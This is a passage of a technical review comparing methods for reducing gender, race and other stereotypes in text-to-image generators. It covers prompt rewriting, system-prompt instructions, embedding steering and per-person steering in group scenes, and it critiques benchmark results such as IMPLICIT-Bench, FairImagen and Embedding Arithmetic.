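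Park and colleagues' figures show that the fixed fairness instruction slightly increased bias in both models, by 0.015 and 0.021, although one version of their paper describes the effect as a minimal reduction. Such small increases may not mean much, but they don't support adding a standard sentence about fairness to every request. Most of FairPro's benefit appeared only when the language model was given the user's prompt, perhaps because "avoid stereotypes" is too vague unless the stereotype is identified. FairPro has to infer the stereotype, whereas the rewriting tested in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) starts from a known one.

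Park and colleagues conclude from the last row that changing the system prompt works better than changing the user's prompt, but the rewriter they tested was weak. It turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify a gender or an ethnicity, so the generator could easily vary the setting and still show a male doctor. Like the fine-tuning study, theirs doesn't test naming a randomly drawn gender in each prompt. If the generator nearly always followed these prompts, this method should score close to 0.25 for gender, far below FairPro's 0.771 and 0.816.

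FairPro's meta-instruction also directs the language model to promote diversity, with no explicit step for first checking whether the setting determines who should appear. FairPro can preserve attributes that the user states, and in the published examples "a male art teacher" stayed male. But CompBias consists of occupations, so it doesn't test a prompt for a German soldier in 1943. The language model might handle such a prompt correctly, or it might repeat Gemini's mistake.

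### Who can change a system prompt

FairPro counts as a prompt-level method because it changes only text, but installing it requires control of the model. Someone who runs Qwen-Image on their own computer has that control, and so does a company that offers the model as a service.

Other users could type FairPro's instruction into the ordinary prompt box, but it might work quite differently there. Qwen-Image discards the hidden states for the system prompt, so a phrase such as "various genders" in the system prompt can influence the picture only through the embedding of the user's words. In the prompt box, the phrase would become part of the embedding, and the generator might treat it as something to draw. A request for one accountant could then produce a group, much as Stable Diffusion tended to draw several people when Bansal and colleagues added a sentence about gender.

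## Requests that contradict the model's default: IMPLICIT-Bench

Naming a gender or ethnicity in the prompt produces a chosen demographic mix only if the generator follows the prompt. Generators usually do this in plain portraits of people at work, but they fail much more often in scenes where they have a strong default and the prompt asks for the opposite.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, found that 24% of the images for "a female police officer" showed men. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, found that eight later open models could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife but not an East Asian husband with a White wife. Both are interracial couples, so a general difficulty with drawing such couples can't explain the difference.

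The most detailed measurements come from *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a September 2026 benchmark by Yue Dai, Ziyang Liu and colleagues at the University of Melbourne. They compared a model's default in a scene with its response to requests for the stereotype and for its opposite in the same scene. In scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, 97% of requests for the stereotype succeeded, compared with only 54% of requests for the opposite.

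### Scenes chosen because a default exists

IMPLICIT-Bench contains 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral, a stereotype, and an anti-stereotype prompt. In one scene, the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field." The stereotype prompt makes the sprinter Black, and the anti-stereotype prompt makes the sprinter White.

The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two older collections for testing language models. Both contain pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Dai and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to turn these pairs into 4,705 candidate scenes and write the prompts. Qwen-Image generated three images from each prompt, each starting from different noise. Two models that can read images, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, then scored each image from 0 (no sign of the stereotype) to 5 (an extreme case of it).

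To find scenes with a default, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta = |n - a| - |n - s|,$$

with $n$ for the neutral image's score, $s$ for the stereotype image's and $a$ for the anti-stereotype image's. If these are 4, 5 and 1, then $\Delta = 3 - 1 = 2$, and the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. A scene stayed in the benchmark if either judge gave it a positive average over the three sets of images. This rule removed 61% of the candidates.

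The benchmark therefore can't show how often ordinary prompts produce stereotypes. According to Qwen3-VL, only about a third of the candidates leaned towards the stereotype before selection. Some scenes also got in by chance. When Dai and colleagues regenerated 300 of the selected scenes from new starting noise, 61% still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9% of 300 rejected scenes.

Twelve student volunteers checked 100 of the scenes and recognised the association as a real stereotype in 76% of their judgments. They also scored the images without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Their average scores were 3.78 for stereotype images, 3.17 for neutral ones and 1.60 for anti-stereotype ones. The two models' scores correlated fairly well with the volunteers' (0.76 and 0.78), though less well outside race, gender, profession and age. For a neutral picture of someone driving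 a golf cart at a resort, the volunteers' average was 4.25 and Qwen3-VL's score was 0.

For the main results, a judge model answered a simpler question about each image. Given the two attributes in random order, it chose the one the image showed, or neither. Qwen3-VL judged every image, and GPT-5.4 did the same as a check.

Many of the attributes aren't demographic. One scene contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one, and another, filed under gender, contrasts wealthy gentlemen with homeless ones. The main compliance results combine all the attributes, so they aren't estimates for gender or race alone. In a sample of 300 candidate scenes, a language model also found a cue for one side in 63% of the neutral prompts, so some of the "defaults" are reasonable responses to the wording.

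### Defaults in four generators

On neutral prompts, Qwen3-VL labeled 52% of Qwen-Image's images as showing the stereotype and 5% as showing the anti-stereotype. The rest showed neither, or Qwen3-VL could not identify the attribute. GPT-5.4 labeled more images "neither" but found a similar imbalance, 37% against 3.5%. The two judges assigned opposite attributes to fewer than 1% of the images.

Dai and colleagues also gave the neutral prompts to three other generators and had Qwen3-VL score the images on the 0–5 scale:

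| Generator | Requests that returned an image | Average stereotype score | Images that matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 100% | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 78.8% | 3.16 | 98.2% |

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched almost every prompt but had the highest stereotype score. A model can evidently draw what a prompt states very well and still fill in the rest with stereotypes.

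Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score but returned no image for 21% of requests, including 44% of those about race and 30% of those about religion. Its average therefore covers a different set of prompts. The missing images probably don't explain its low score, because on 297 scenes that all four generators drew at least once, it scored 2.87 and the others scored between 3.11 and 3.29. A third judge, InternVL3, scored Stable Diffusion 3 lowest on the same scenes.

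Some of the images may be missing because of how the prompts were worded. "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" reads more like an essay title than a description of a picture, and Nano Banana 2 answered some prompts about race and religion with text in its chat interface.

### Requests on both sides of the stereotype

Dai and colleagues then tested the stereotype and anti-stereotype prompts on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. For each model, they grouped the scenes by how many of that model's three neutral images showed the stereotype.

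| Model and neutral images showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, none | 667 | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen-Image, one or two | 398 | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| Qwen-Image, all three | 765 | 97% | 54% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, none | 788 | 27% | 27% | 4% |
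| Stable Diffusion 3, one or two | 414 | 77% | 37% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, all three | 614 | 96% | 38% | 48% |

One of the clearest failures is a prompt for "a woman mover helping with relocation", for which Qwen-Image drew a man all three times.

The gap between the two kinds of request grows as the model's default gets stronger. Part of that growth is expected, because a model that draws a man for "a mover" will almost certainly draw one for "a man mover". Compliance with anti-stereotype requests doesn't fall, and is almost the same in the moderate- and strong-default groups.

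The failed images are better evidence that defaults interfere with requests. In scenes without a default, failed anti-stereotype requests usually produced neither the stereotypical attribute nor the requested one, perhaps because the requested one was hard to draw or recognise. In scenes with the strongest defaults, two-thirds of Qwen-Image's failures showed the stereotype.

This pattern held up in several checks. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 97% of stereotype requests and 59% of anti-stereotype requests in the strongest group succeeded. Another 23% of the anti-stereotype requests produced the stereotype instead. Regenerating 300 scenes from new starting noise gave 98%, 52% and 32%. The asymmetry was larger in Stable Diffusion 3, which wasn't used to select the scenes, than in Qwen-Image. Dai and colleagues didn't test such requests on GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2, which may do better because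 they generally follow prompts more closely.

Even so, 54% is far below the compliance rates in studies of portraits. Stable Diffusion almost always drew the gender that PreciseDebias had written into the prompt. In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) asked the open generator HiDream-O1-Image for headshots of healthcare workers of a stated gender, age group and race. All three attributes were correct in 97.4% of the images.

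In that test, when the prompts had no demographic words, all 1,000 of HiDream's images showed young women, from only three of the 16 possible groups. But it drew all 16 groups when the prompts named them. A strong default therefore doesn't always override an explicit request, at least when the picture is simple and the attribute is easy to see. When Jiang and colleagues asked for three people with a specified combination of genders, ages and races, the compliance rate fell to 22%.

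### When no mix of requests can reach the target

Software that chooses attributes at random can compensate for failed requests by making those requests more often. *IMPLICIT-Bench* lets readers calculate how much this can compensate, using the same reasoning about mixtures as for randomly drawn attributes.

Let $r$ be the share of requests that ask for the anti-stereotype. Let $S$ be the success rate of stereotype requests, $A$ the success rate of anti-stereotype requests, and $L$ the share of anti-stereotype requests that produce the stereotype instead. Assume that stereotype requests never produce the anti-stereotype. This is nearly true for the strongest defaults, where fewer than 4% could in either model. The shares of images are then

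$$\text{anti-stereotype} = rA, \qquad \text{stereotype} = (1-r)S + rL.$$

For Qwen-Image's strongest defaults, $S = 0.973$, $A = 0.535$ and $L = 0.310$. If half the prompts specify the stereotype and half the anti-stereotype, about 64% of the images show the stereotype, 27% show the anti-stereotype and 9% show neither.

Setting the two shares equal gives

$$r = \frac{S}{S + A - L} = \frac{0.973}{0.973 + 0.535 - 0.310} \approx 0.81.$$

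For the stereotype and the anti-stereotype to appear equally often, about 81% of the requests would have to ask for the anti-stereotype. Each would then appear in about 43% of the images, and about 13% would show neither. The required share depends on the judge, and GPT-5.4's labels put it at 72%.

Since $r$ can't exceed 1, this works only if $A$ is at least as large as $L$. If a request for the anti-stereotype produces the stereotype more often than the anti-stereotype, no mix of the two requests gives equal shares. This happens with Stable Diffusion 3 in its strongest group. Even if every prompt asks for the anti-stereotype, 38% of the images show it and 48% show the stereotype. Adding neutral prompts wouldn't help, because they produced the stereotype every time in these scenes.

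The same reasoning gives a limit for other targets. Among images that show either attribute, the anti-stereotype's share is highest when every request asks for it, and that share is

$$\frac{A}{A+L}.$$

Changing the mix of requests can produce the anti-stereotype in at most 63% of such pictures with Qwen-Image and 44% with Stable Diffusion 3. A newspaper that wanted 70% couldn't get it from either model this way.

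These are averages over hundreds of scenes, and single scenes can differ greatly from them. If Qwen-Image always draws a man for "a woman mover", asking for a woman 81% of the time still produces only men. In a scene where every request succeeds, the same rule produces 81% anti-stereotype images, which overshoots. Software would have to measure compliance separately for each scene, which takes many more than three images.

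Discarding unwanted images can get past the limit without changing the prompt or the generator. Jiang and colleagues propose software that first picks a random list of attributes to return, then generates images until it can fill the list. At Stable Diffusion 3's average rates, asking only for the anti-stereotype would produce 25 images of each kind after about 66 attempts, and the software could discard the rest. This method takes extra computation and requires a reliable classifier, and it can't help when the model never draws a mover as a woman.

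### Knowing which stereotype a prompt evokes

Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults on the neutral prompts. They compared prompt rewriting, a prompt-level method, with embedding steering, a built-in one, and gave both methods the same information about the stereotype.

For rewriting, Qwen3-VL received the neutral prompt and instructions to make the image less stereotypical while keeping the subject and scene. For steering, the software left the words alone and changed the text embedding $e$ to

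$$e + 2\,[\mathrm{Enc}(t_a) - \mathrm{Enc}(t_s)],$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the text encoder and $t_a$ and $t_s$ are an anti-stereotype text and a stereotype text. In the mover scene, the best version subtracted the embedding of the prompt for a man mover from that of the prompt for a woman mover.

Each image received a stereotype score $b$ from 0 to 5 and a mark $Y$, which was 1 if the image still matched the neutral prompt and 0 if it didn't. The combined score was

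$$100 \times \text{average of } Y\,(1 - b/5).$$

A matching image with a stereotype score of 2 therefore earned 60 points, and an image of the wrong scene earned none. The table shows changes from the unmodified model's average of 27.4. "Retrieved" means the software searched the benchmark's list of stereotypes for the one closest to the prompt.

| Information about the stereotype | Rewriting | Steering with the two attributes | Steering with the two full prompts |
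|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Retrieved from the full list | +2.9 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Retrieved after removing the scene's own stereotype | −1.2 | −1.7 | −4.0 |
| The scene's own stereotype | +8.6 | +7.9 | +9.5 |

Information about the stereotype made more difference than the choice between rewriting and the better forms of steering. Rewriting had no clear effect without this information (the change of −0.8 is within the margin of error), but with it, rewriting and the best steering method scored within a point of each other. The steering method reduced the stereotype score further, to 1.99 compared with 2.60 for rewriting, but rewriting kept more images on the subject (80% compared with 68%).

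When a language model wrote the two contrasting texts used for steering, the stereotype score fell to 1.01, but only 23% of the images still matched the prompt. The combined score dropped by 12.6 points, even though the language model had the right stereotype.

Retrieval found the right stereotype for only 40% of the prompts. For the others, it often found one with the same subject but the wrong contrast. For a scene with an army commander, the recorded stereotype was that he would look intimidating rather than kind, but retrieval returned a contrast between smart and scruffy clothes. The third row of the table is the better guide to new prompts, because their stereotypes may not be on any list. Every method made the score in that row worse.

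For a few occupations, the stereotype is easy to predict. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Qwen-Image, on prompts for 92 occupations with no setting, with a related setting and activity, and with unrelated ones. In all four models, about 99% of nurses were women and at least 97% of carpenters were men across these conditions. Kolli and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate stable defaults, but they suggest that a short list of occupations could cover some common cases.

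Other defaults depend on details that no list of occupations would include. Plitsis and colleagues found that adding the colour pink, a child or the act of reading to a scene made Stable Diffusion more likely to draw a woman. Dai and colleagues found that the direction of the bias for the same subject could change with the scene. This is also a problem for FairPro.

The advantage from knowing the stereotype is less secure than the table suggests, because Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the results. When InternVL3 scored the images for 297 scenes, rewriting and all the steering methods tested still reduced the stereotype score, but none significantly improved the combined score. Rewriting changed it by −1.9 and the two better steering methods by +1.9 and −2.5, all within the margin of error. InternVL3 gave the original images much lower stereotype scores, so there was less room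 to reduce them and any loss of accuracy had more effect on the combined score. However, InternVL3's scores correlated less well with the volunteers' (0.46) than Qwen3-VL's did, so they aren't conclusive either.

The test also left out the most obvious use of the stereotype information, which was to ask for the opposite. Given the stereotype for the mover scene, the rewriter produced "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender." General instructions like this had little effect in the ENTIGEN experiments. Steering, by contrast, pushed directly towards a woman.

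Naming the attribute in the prompt probably reduces stereotypes more than either of the methods Dai and colleagues compared, even with compliance as low as *IMPLICIT-Bench* found. The benchmark's own anti-stereotype prompts name the attribute. On the same 297 scenes, Qwen3-VL gave the images from those prompts an average stereotype score of 0.90, compared with 2.62 for rewriting and 1.83 for steering with the full prompts. Dai and colleagues don't report a combined score for the anti-stereotype prompts, but they wrote them to keep the scene the same.

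The combined score is highest when no image shows the stereotype, not when the mix is balanced, so a model that drew only women as movers would score higher than one that drew women half the time. For a company that wants equal shares, a high score could mean that the method has overcorrected.

Luo and colleagues compared prompt rewriting with fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and naming a group again did slightly better. On their 0–100 scale for neutral prompts, where higher is better, PreciseDebias raised the score from 86.6 to 93.4, and the fine-tuned model from Shen and colleagues raised it to 92.3. The comparison may have favoured PreciseDebias, because the score measured closeness to real-world demographic shares, whereas Shen and colleagues had trained their model towards equal shares.

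### KG-FairDiff's stored list

*KG-FairDiff* (2026), by Davoodi and colleagues, rewrites prompts using a stored list. The researchers compiled about 1,200 short statements that record stereotypes, their opposites and facts about non-Western cultures. For each prompt, the software retrieves the five closest statements and gives them to GPT-4o, which rewrites the prompt. GPT-4o then rates the new version for bias, inclusiveness and cultural appropriateness in a separate call.

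The system accepts a rewrite if this rating is at least 0.75 out of 1 and the text is similar enough to the original. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times. After five failures, the published procedure uses the last rewrite anyway. The check does not involve any images, although Davoodi and colleagues describe the process as accepting only prompts that reduce a measure of demographic imbalance.

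The rewrites can be elaborate. One turned a request for a close-up of smiling doctors into a scene with young Indian interns, Korean specialists in traditional dress, Greek doctors in graduation clothes and an American doctor using sign language. Unlike the phrase "regardless of gender", this rewrite specifies whom to draw. But it also gives the user a very different picture from the one requested, and putting doctors in national costume is arguably a new stereotype.

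Davoodi and colleagues tested the system on 100 prompts covering 50 occupations. The table shows how far the overall mix of race and gender was from equal shares, before and after rewriting. A score of zero means equal shares, and the worst possible score is about 0.35 for the seven racial groups and 0.5 for gender.

| Generator | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.05 → 0.01 |
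| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Z-Image | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 0.19 → 0.16 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.18 |
| Qwen's image model | 0.30 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.06 |

Racial balance improved in the three generators that started with the largest skews and got slightly worse in the other four. The conclusion that *KG-FairDiff* "consistently and substantially" reduces bias is therefore wrong for race. The paper also lists an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, but all its figures are identical to GPT-Image-1's, probably because of a copying error.

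These scores pool all the occupations, so opposite skews can cancel out. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the overall gender mix moved from about 54–46 to 68–32, but the average prompt's distance from an equal split fell from 27 to 21 percentage points. Individual occupations became somewhat more balanced, but more of them leaned the same way. Davoodi and colleagues acknowledge the worse overall result and suggest that the new prompts conflicted with filters built into the model. They don't test this explanation, which seems doubtful for an open model that anyone can run without such filters.

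In a test on an older version of Stable Diffusion, *KG-FairDiff* reduced racial imbalance by 0.13, slightly more than PreciseDebias (0.10). The comparison with FairImagen is less informative because the two methods ran on different versions of Stable Diffusion.

These tests don't measure how much the stored list contributes, because Davoodi and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o without it. The closest substitute is the rewriting test in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, where retrieval from a list turned a change of −0.8 into a gain of 2.9. But that list contained the right stereotype for every prompt, and the gain disappeared when the researchers removed it.

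The face detector also found 395 fewer faces after *KG-FairDiff* rewrote the prompts for the older Stable Diffusion model. Davoodi and colleagues attribute this partly to the detector's weaker performance on non-Western faces. If they are right, the measured racial mix omits some of the people the rewriting was meant to add.

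## Editing text embeddings, and scenes with several people

Software can leave a prompt unchanged and edit its text embedding. This needs no retraining, and in portraits of one person it can bring the genders close to an even split. But when Fu and colleagues compared their embedding edit with prompts that named the attributes explicitly, the prompts produced a more even mix of genders and races. Pictures of several people are harder for both approaches. A single edit tends to make everyone in a picture alike, and a generator can attach an attribute in the prompt to the wrong person.

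### Removing a direction: FairImagen

Fu and colleagues built FairImagen for Stable Diffusion 3. The method starts from a small set of prompts that name a demographic group, such as "a lady playing computer". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and FairImagen averages the embeddings for each group to find the directions in which the groups differ.

Suppose a text embedding had only two numbers instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. The first measures how much the text is about nursing, and the second runs from female (negative) to male (positive). "A male nurse" is at (3, 1), "a female nurse" at (3, −1) and "a nurse" at (3, −0.6). The male and female prompts differ only in the second number, so the software sets it to zero, which moves "a nurse" to (3, 0).

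Real directions are less tidy. If the encoder associates nursing with women, the direction from women to men might be (−0.6, 0.8), which points partly away from nursing. Removing everything along it would move "a nurse" to about (1.6, 1.2), and almost half of the nursing content would disappear along with the gender. FairImagen therefore searches for a set of directions $P$ that is worth keeping, by minimising

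$$-\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma_X P) + \lambda \lVert BP \rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term favours directions along which the training prompts vary a lot, as measured by $\Sigma_X$, because these carry most of the meaning. The matrix $B$ holds the average embedding of each group, so the second term penalises directions that reveal the group. A larger $\lambda$ removes more demographic information. The edited embedding is $PP^\top e$, where $e$ is the original.

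Removing gender from an embedding doesn't guarantee an even mix of genders, because the denoiser may still favor one by default. It may also generate oddly neutral faces. FairImagen therefore adds a random shift along a group's direction, with a size sampled from the training prompts. In the example, (3, 0) might become (3, 0.9) for one image and (3, −1.1) for another.

Most of FairImagen's gain in fairness seems to come from the push along the gender direction. On a fairness score where 1 means equal shares, FairImagen reached 0.46 with that push, but only 0.17 with random noise in no particular direction. The original embedding scored 0.14. So FairImagen works rather like drawing an attribute at random and putting it back in, although Fu and colleagues present it as a way to remove demographic information.

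### How explicit prompts compared

The main test covered 100 occupations, with 12 images for each. Fu and colleagues had tuned the methods on 20 other occupations. The table shows fairness scores when each method targeted the attribute in that column:

| Method | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, unchanged | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| General instruction ("Please avoid gender bias.") | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
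| SDID (adds a single group direction) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| FairImagen | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Explicit attribute prompts, spread evenly | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

These scores mean the majority gender's average share fell from about 92% to 72% with FairImagen and to 63% with explicit prompts. Prompt alignment was nearly the same for both (0.771 and 0.766), and the explicit prompts gave better image quality (0.586 against 0.541). Prompts divided evenly by gender should have scored close to 1 for gender, so either the generator didn't follow some requests or the classifier mislabelled some faces.

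Age is the exception, because naming an age group barely changed the mix, while FairImagen more than doubled the score. Fu and colleagues don't explain this. Their classifier may be poor at judging age, but it also labelled FairImagen's images, so that can't be the whole reason. The result is a warning that a generator can follow a request for a woman much better than a request for somebody middle-aged.

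In a table comparing families of methods, Fu and colleagues mark prompt-based methods as unable to generalise to new prompts and weak at reducing bias. They don't test the first claim, and their results for gender and race contradict both claims, since explicit prompts did best on occupations not used in the tuning. They object that somebody has to design a prompt for every image. That was true of their baseline, but software such as PreciseDebias can design the prompts automatically.

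A better argument for FairImagen comes from prompts whose context settles the gender, such as "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". FairImagen still produced mostly men for these, while the explicit prompts added some women, which is the problem Gemini had with German soldiers. An edit that leaves such prompts alone would be valuable. But the explicit prompts added women because the software inserted requests for them, and a rewriter that checked the context first could have left those requests out. The share of women also rose only slightly, so the generator probably failed to follow many of the requests.

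The difference between asking for balance and naming a group also appears in newer models. Jiang and colleagues prompted HiDream-O1-Image to choose one of 16 combinations of gender, age and race at random and draw a matching person. The 1,000 headshots showed only women and covered just five combinations, whereas prompts that named the combination produced all 16.

FairImagen works with other text encoders at almost the same level, and Zhong and colleagues later adapted it to video.

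### Adding a direction: Embedding Arithmetic

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, skip the removal step and only add. They encode "a photo of a doctor" and the same prompt with "male" inserted, subtract the first embedding from the second, and repeat this for ten occupations. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction $v_A$ for attribute $A$. To generate an image, the software picks an attribute at random and conditions the generator on

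$$e + \alpha\, v_A ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the two-number example, "a nurse" at (3, −0.6) moves to (3, 0.65) if the direction is (0, 1) and $\alpha$ is 1.25. Dai and colleagues' steering with a known stereotype uses the same kind of subtraction but calculates a new direction for each prompt.

Averaging the direction over several occupations works better than calculating it from one. With a direction calculated from "mechanic" alone, 96% of the carpenters were still men, whereas small mixed sets of occupations gave a roughly even split. The directions for "male" and "female" point partly the same way, perhaps because both words make it clearer that the text is about a person. Reversing the male direction therefore doesn't give the female one, and the software stores a separate direction for each group.

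The researchers tested the method on FLUX.1-dev with 100 portraits of each of four occupations: firefighter, mechanic, flight attendant and nurse. They measured diversity as entropy, which is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when the groups are equal. To measure whether the content survived, they asked three models that read images whether the person was, for example, a nurse, and averaged the probability of "yes". These are averages over the four occupations:

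| Method | Gender diversity | Race diversity | Content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| DebiasVL | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Embedding Arithmetic, gender only | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Embedding Arithmetic, gender and race | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

These are large improvements with almost no loss of content, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gave similar results. However, entropy can be fairly high even when a split is uneven. Nurses scored 0.68 for gender when the method steered gender and race together, which means a split of about 82 to 18. This may be partly because the main test used a fixed strength of 1.25 for every occupation. In a separate test, carpenters switched from men to women at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses switched from women to men only at about 1.5. The main test was also slightly easier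 than the paper suggests, because "mechanic", one of the four supposedly unseen occupations, was among the ten used to calculate the directions.

The study includes no prompt baseline, so it can't show that adding a direction works better than typing "a male nurse". The omission is strange because the method gets its directions from such prompts. The method's advantage over prompting may be its strength setting, which prompts don't offer.

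### Why one direction makes a group alike

*Embedding Arithmetic* warns that its edit applies to the whole picture, so "a team of doctors" might come out as a team of similar people. Suppose software generates eight pictures of three nurses and gives each picture a different combination of gender and race. The first shows three Black women, the second shows three Asian men, and the rest follow the same pattern. Each of the eight combinations appears three times, so the set is perfectly balanced even though all the nurses in any one picture have the same gender and race.

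The same two researchers measured this effect and proposed a remedy. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, steer each person separately:

1. The generator runs normally for the first few denoising steps, until the rough layout has formed.
2. A small extra network reads the denoiser's attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the image influence each other, and marks the region that each person occupies.
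3. The software assigns each person a gender and race at random.
4. For the next few steps, the denoiser makes one normal prediction and one extra prediction per person, using an embedding shifted towards that person's group. The software applies each extra prediction only inside that person's region.
5. The remaining steps run normally.

If $\hat v$ is the normal prediction, $\hat v^{(i)}$ the shifted one for person $i$ and $M_i$ a mask that is 1 inside that person's region and 0 elsewhere, the combined prediction is

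$$\hat v + \lambda \sum_i (\hat v^{(i)} - \hat v)\, M_i .$$

With $M_i = 1$ everywhere, every shift would affect everybody.

The test covered 30 occupations and groups of two to four people, with 4,500 images per method on each of two generators. "Diversity" in the table is the entropy of gender and race within an image, where 1 is the most varied group possible. The other columns measure imbalance across all images, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means only one demographic group appears.

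| Method | FLUX.1-dev: diversity | Race imbalance | Gender imbalance | SD 3.5 Large: diversity | Race imbalance | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Embedding Arithmetic | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| SDID | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| RespoDiff (trained change inside the denoiser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
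| FairImagen | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Spatially gated steering | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Embedding Arithmetic came closest to racial balance overall, but it made the people within each picture more alike than before. Steering each person separately produced by far the most varied groups. It also improved overall balance, which is more informative because, as the researchers acknowledge, assigning people different attributes almost guarantees a varied group. In a blind comparison, 65 participants judged the pictures made this way more diverse than those of every other method about nine times in ten.

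The overall balance is still far from even, since a gender imbalance of 0.50 on FLUX means a split of 75 to 25. CEOs remained about 99% one gender, so the extra variety among them came entirely from race. A racial group that never appears gives a racial imbalance of 0.33, and 25 of the 30 occupations scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on FLUX, which suggests that the method hardly ever produced one of the four racial groups.

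The test of FairImagen was probably inadequate. The researchers applied its projection only to the embedding that summarises the whole prompt, whereas the original also edits the embeddings of individual tokens. Their description of the adapted version doesn't mention the random push that made the biggest difference in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Even so, the adapted version reduced racial imbalance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.62 to 0.39, which contradicts the researchers' statement that its results stayed close to the unchanged model's on both generators.

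Steering each person slows generation and becomes less accurate as the number of people grows. A picture of four people took 16.8 seconds instead of 7.8. In one test, people's apparent race matched the assigned one 84% of the time in pairs but 64% in groups of four, partly because the extra network separated overlapping people poorly. The method also doesn't account for what the user asked for, so a request for "four male doctors" will still produce some women unless other software detects the request first.

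### Prompts for several people

The obvious alternative is to describe each person in the prompt, as in "a Black female nurse, an Asian male nurse and a White female nurse standing together". The steering study didn't test this or any other prompt baseline.

It does show that a prompt can give everyone in a picture the same attributes. To check their classifier, the researchers used prompts such as "a group of three Black women" on both generators and kept the pictures with the right number of faces. The classifier's labels matched the requested race for 95.7% of the faces and the requested gender for 99.7%. A company could therefore use prompts to vary these attributes from one group to another, but everyone within a group would look alike in those attributes, as with Embedding Arithmetic.

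Mixed groups are much harder to generate correctly than single headshots. HiDream gets 97.4% of single headshots right. If it handled each person in a trio as reliably, about 92% of trios would be entirely correct ($0.974^3 \approx 0.92$), but the actual rate in Jiang and colleagues' test was far lower. The models that Luo and colleagues tested had similar trouble with some interracial couples.

A likely cause is leakage between descriptions. The text encoder mixes information from neighbouring words, and the denoiser can use words that describe one person when it draws another. "Black" may then affect the wrong nurse, or all three. Some methods keep the descriptions apart by confining each to a box in the picture, but the user has to supply the layout.

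Asking for two people in one picture also brings out stereotypes that don't appear in single portraits. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked DALL-E 3 for pairs such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. People in stereotypically male jobs were men in 35% of the single portraits but about 75% of the paired pictures. A test on single portraits alone would have suggested that DALL-E 3 drew too few men in these jobs.

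Wan and Chang then added a sentence from the ENTIGEN experiments to their prompts, adapting it to cover two jobs. For the most stereotyped occupations, the share of people who fitted the stereotype fell from 96% to 63%. For pairs that differed in rank, such as a manager and an employee, it fell from 59% to 44%. They correctly describe the second result as overshooting, though 44% is closer to an even split than 59%.

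FairCritic got better results by having a model look at the pictures first. GPT-4 with vision examines several sample images and writes guidelines about any bias it finds, and the software adds these to the prompt. After one round, 51% of the people in the occupation test fitted the stereotype, as did about 53% in the rank test. Because FairCritic changes only the prompt, this shows that a prompt-level method can balance two-person scenes, at least on DALL-E 3. The tests didn't cover race or larger groups.

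Some newer models already vary the people in group scenes by default. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 showed no significant bias towards men in pictures of several software workers. Imagen 4 was still biased towards men, but much less than in pictures of one person. Most groups from both models had a mix of skin tones. These results cover a single industry, and the variety could come from the image models themselves or from hidden prompt rewriting.

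### Biases that depend on combinations of words

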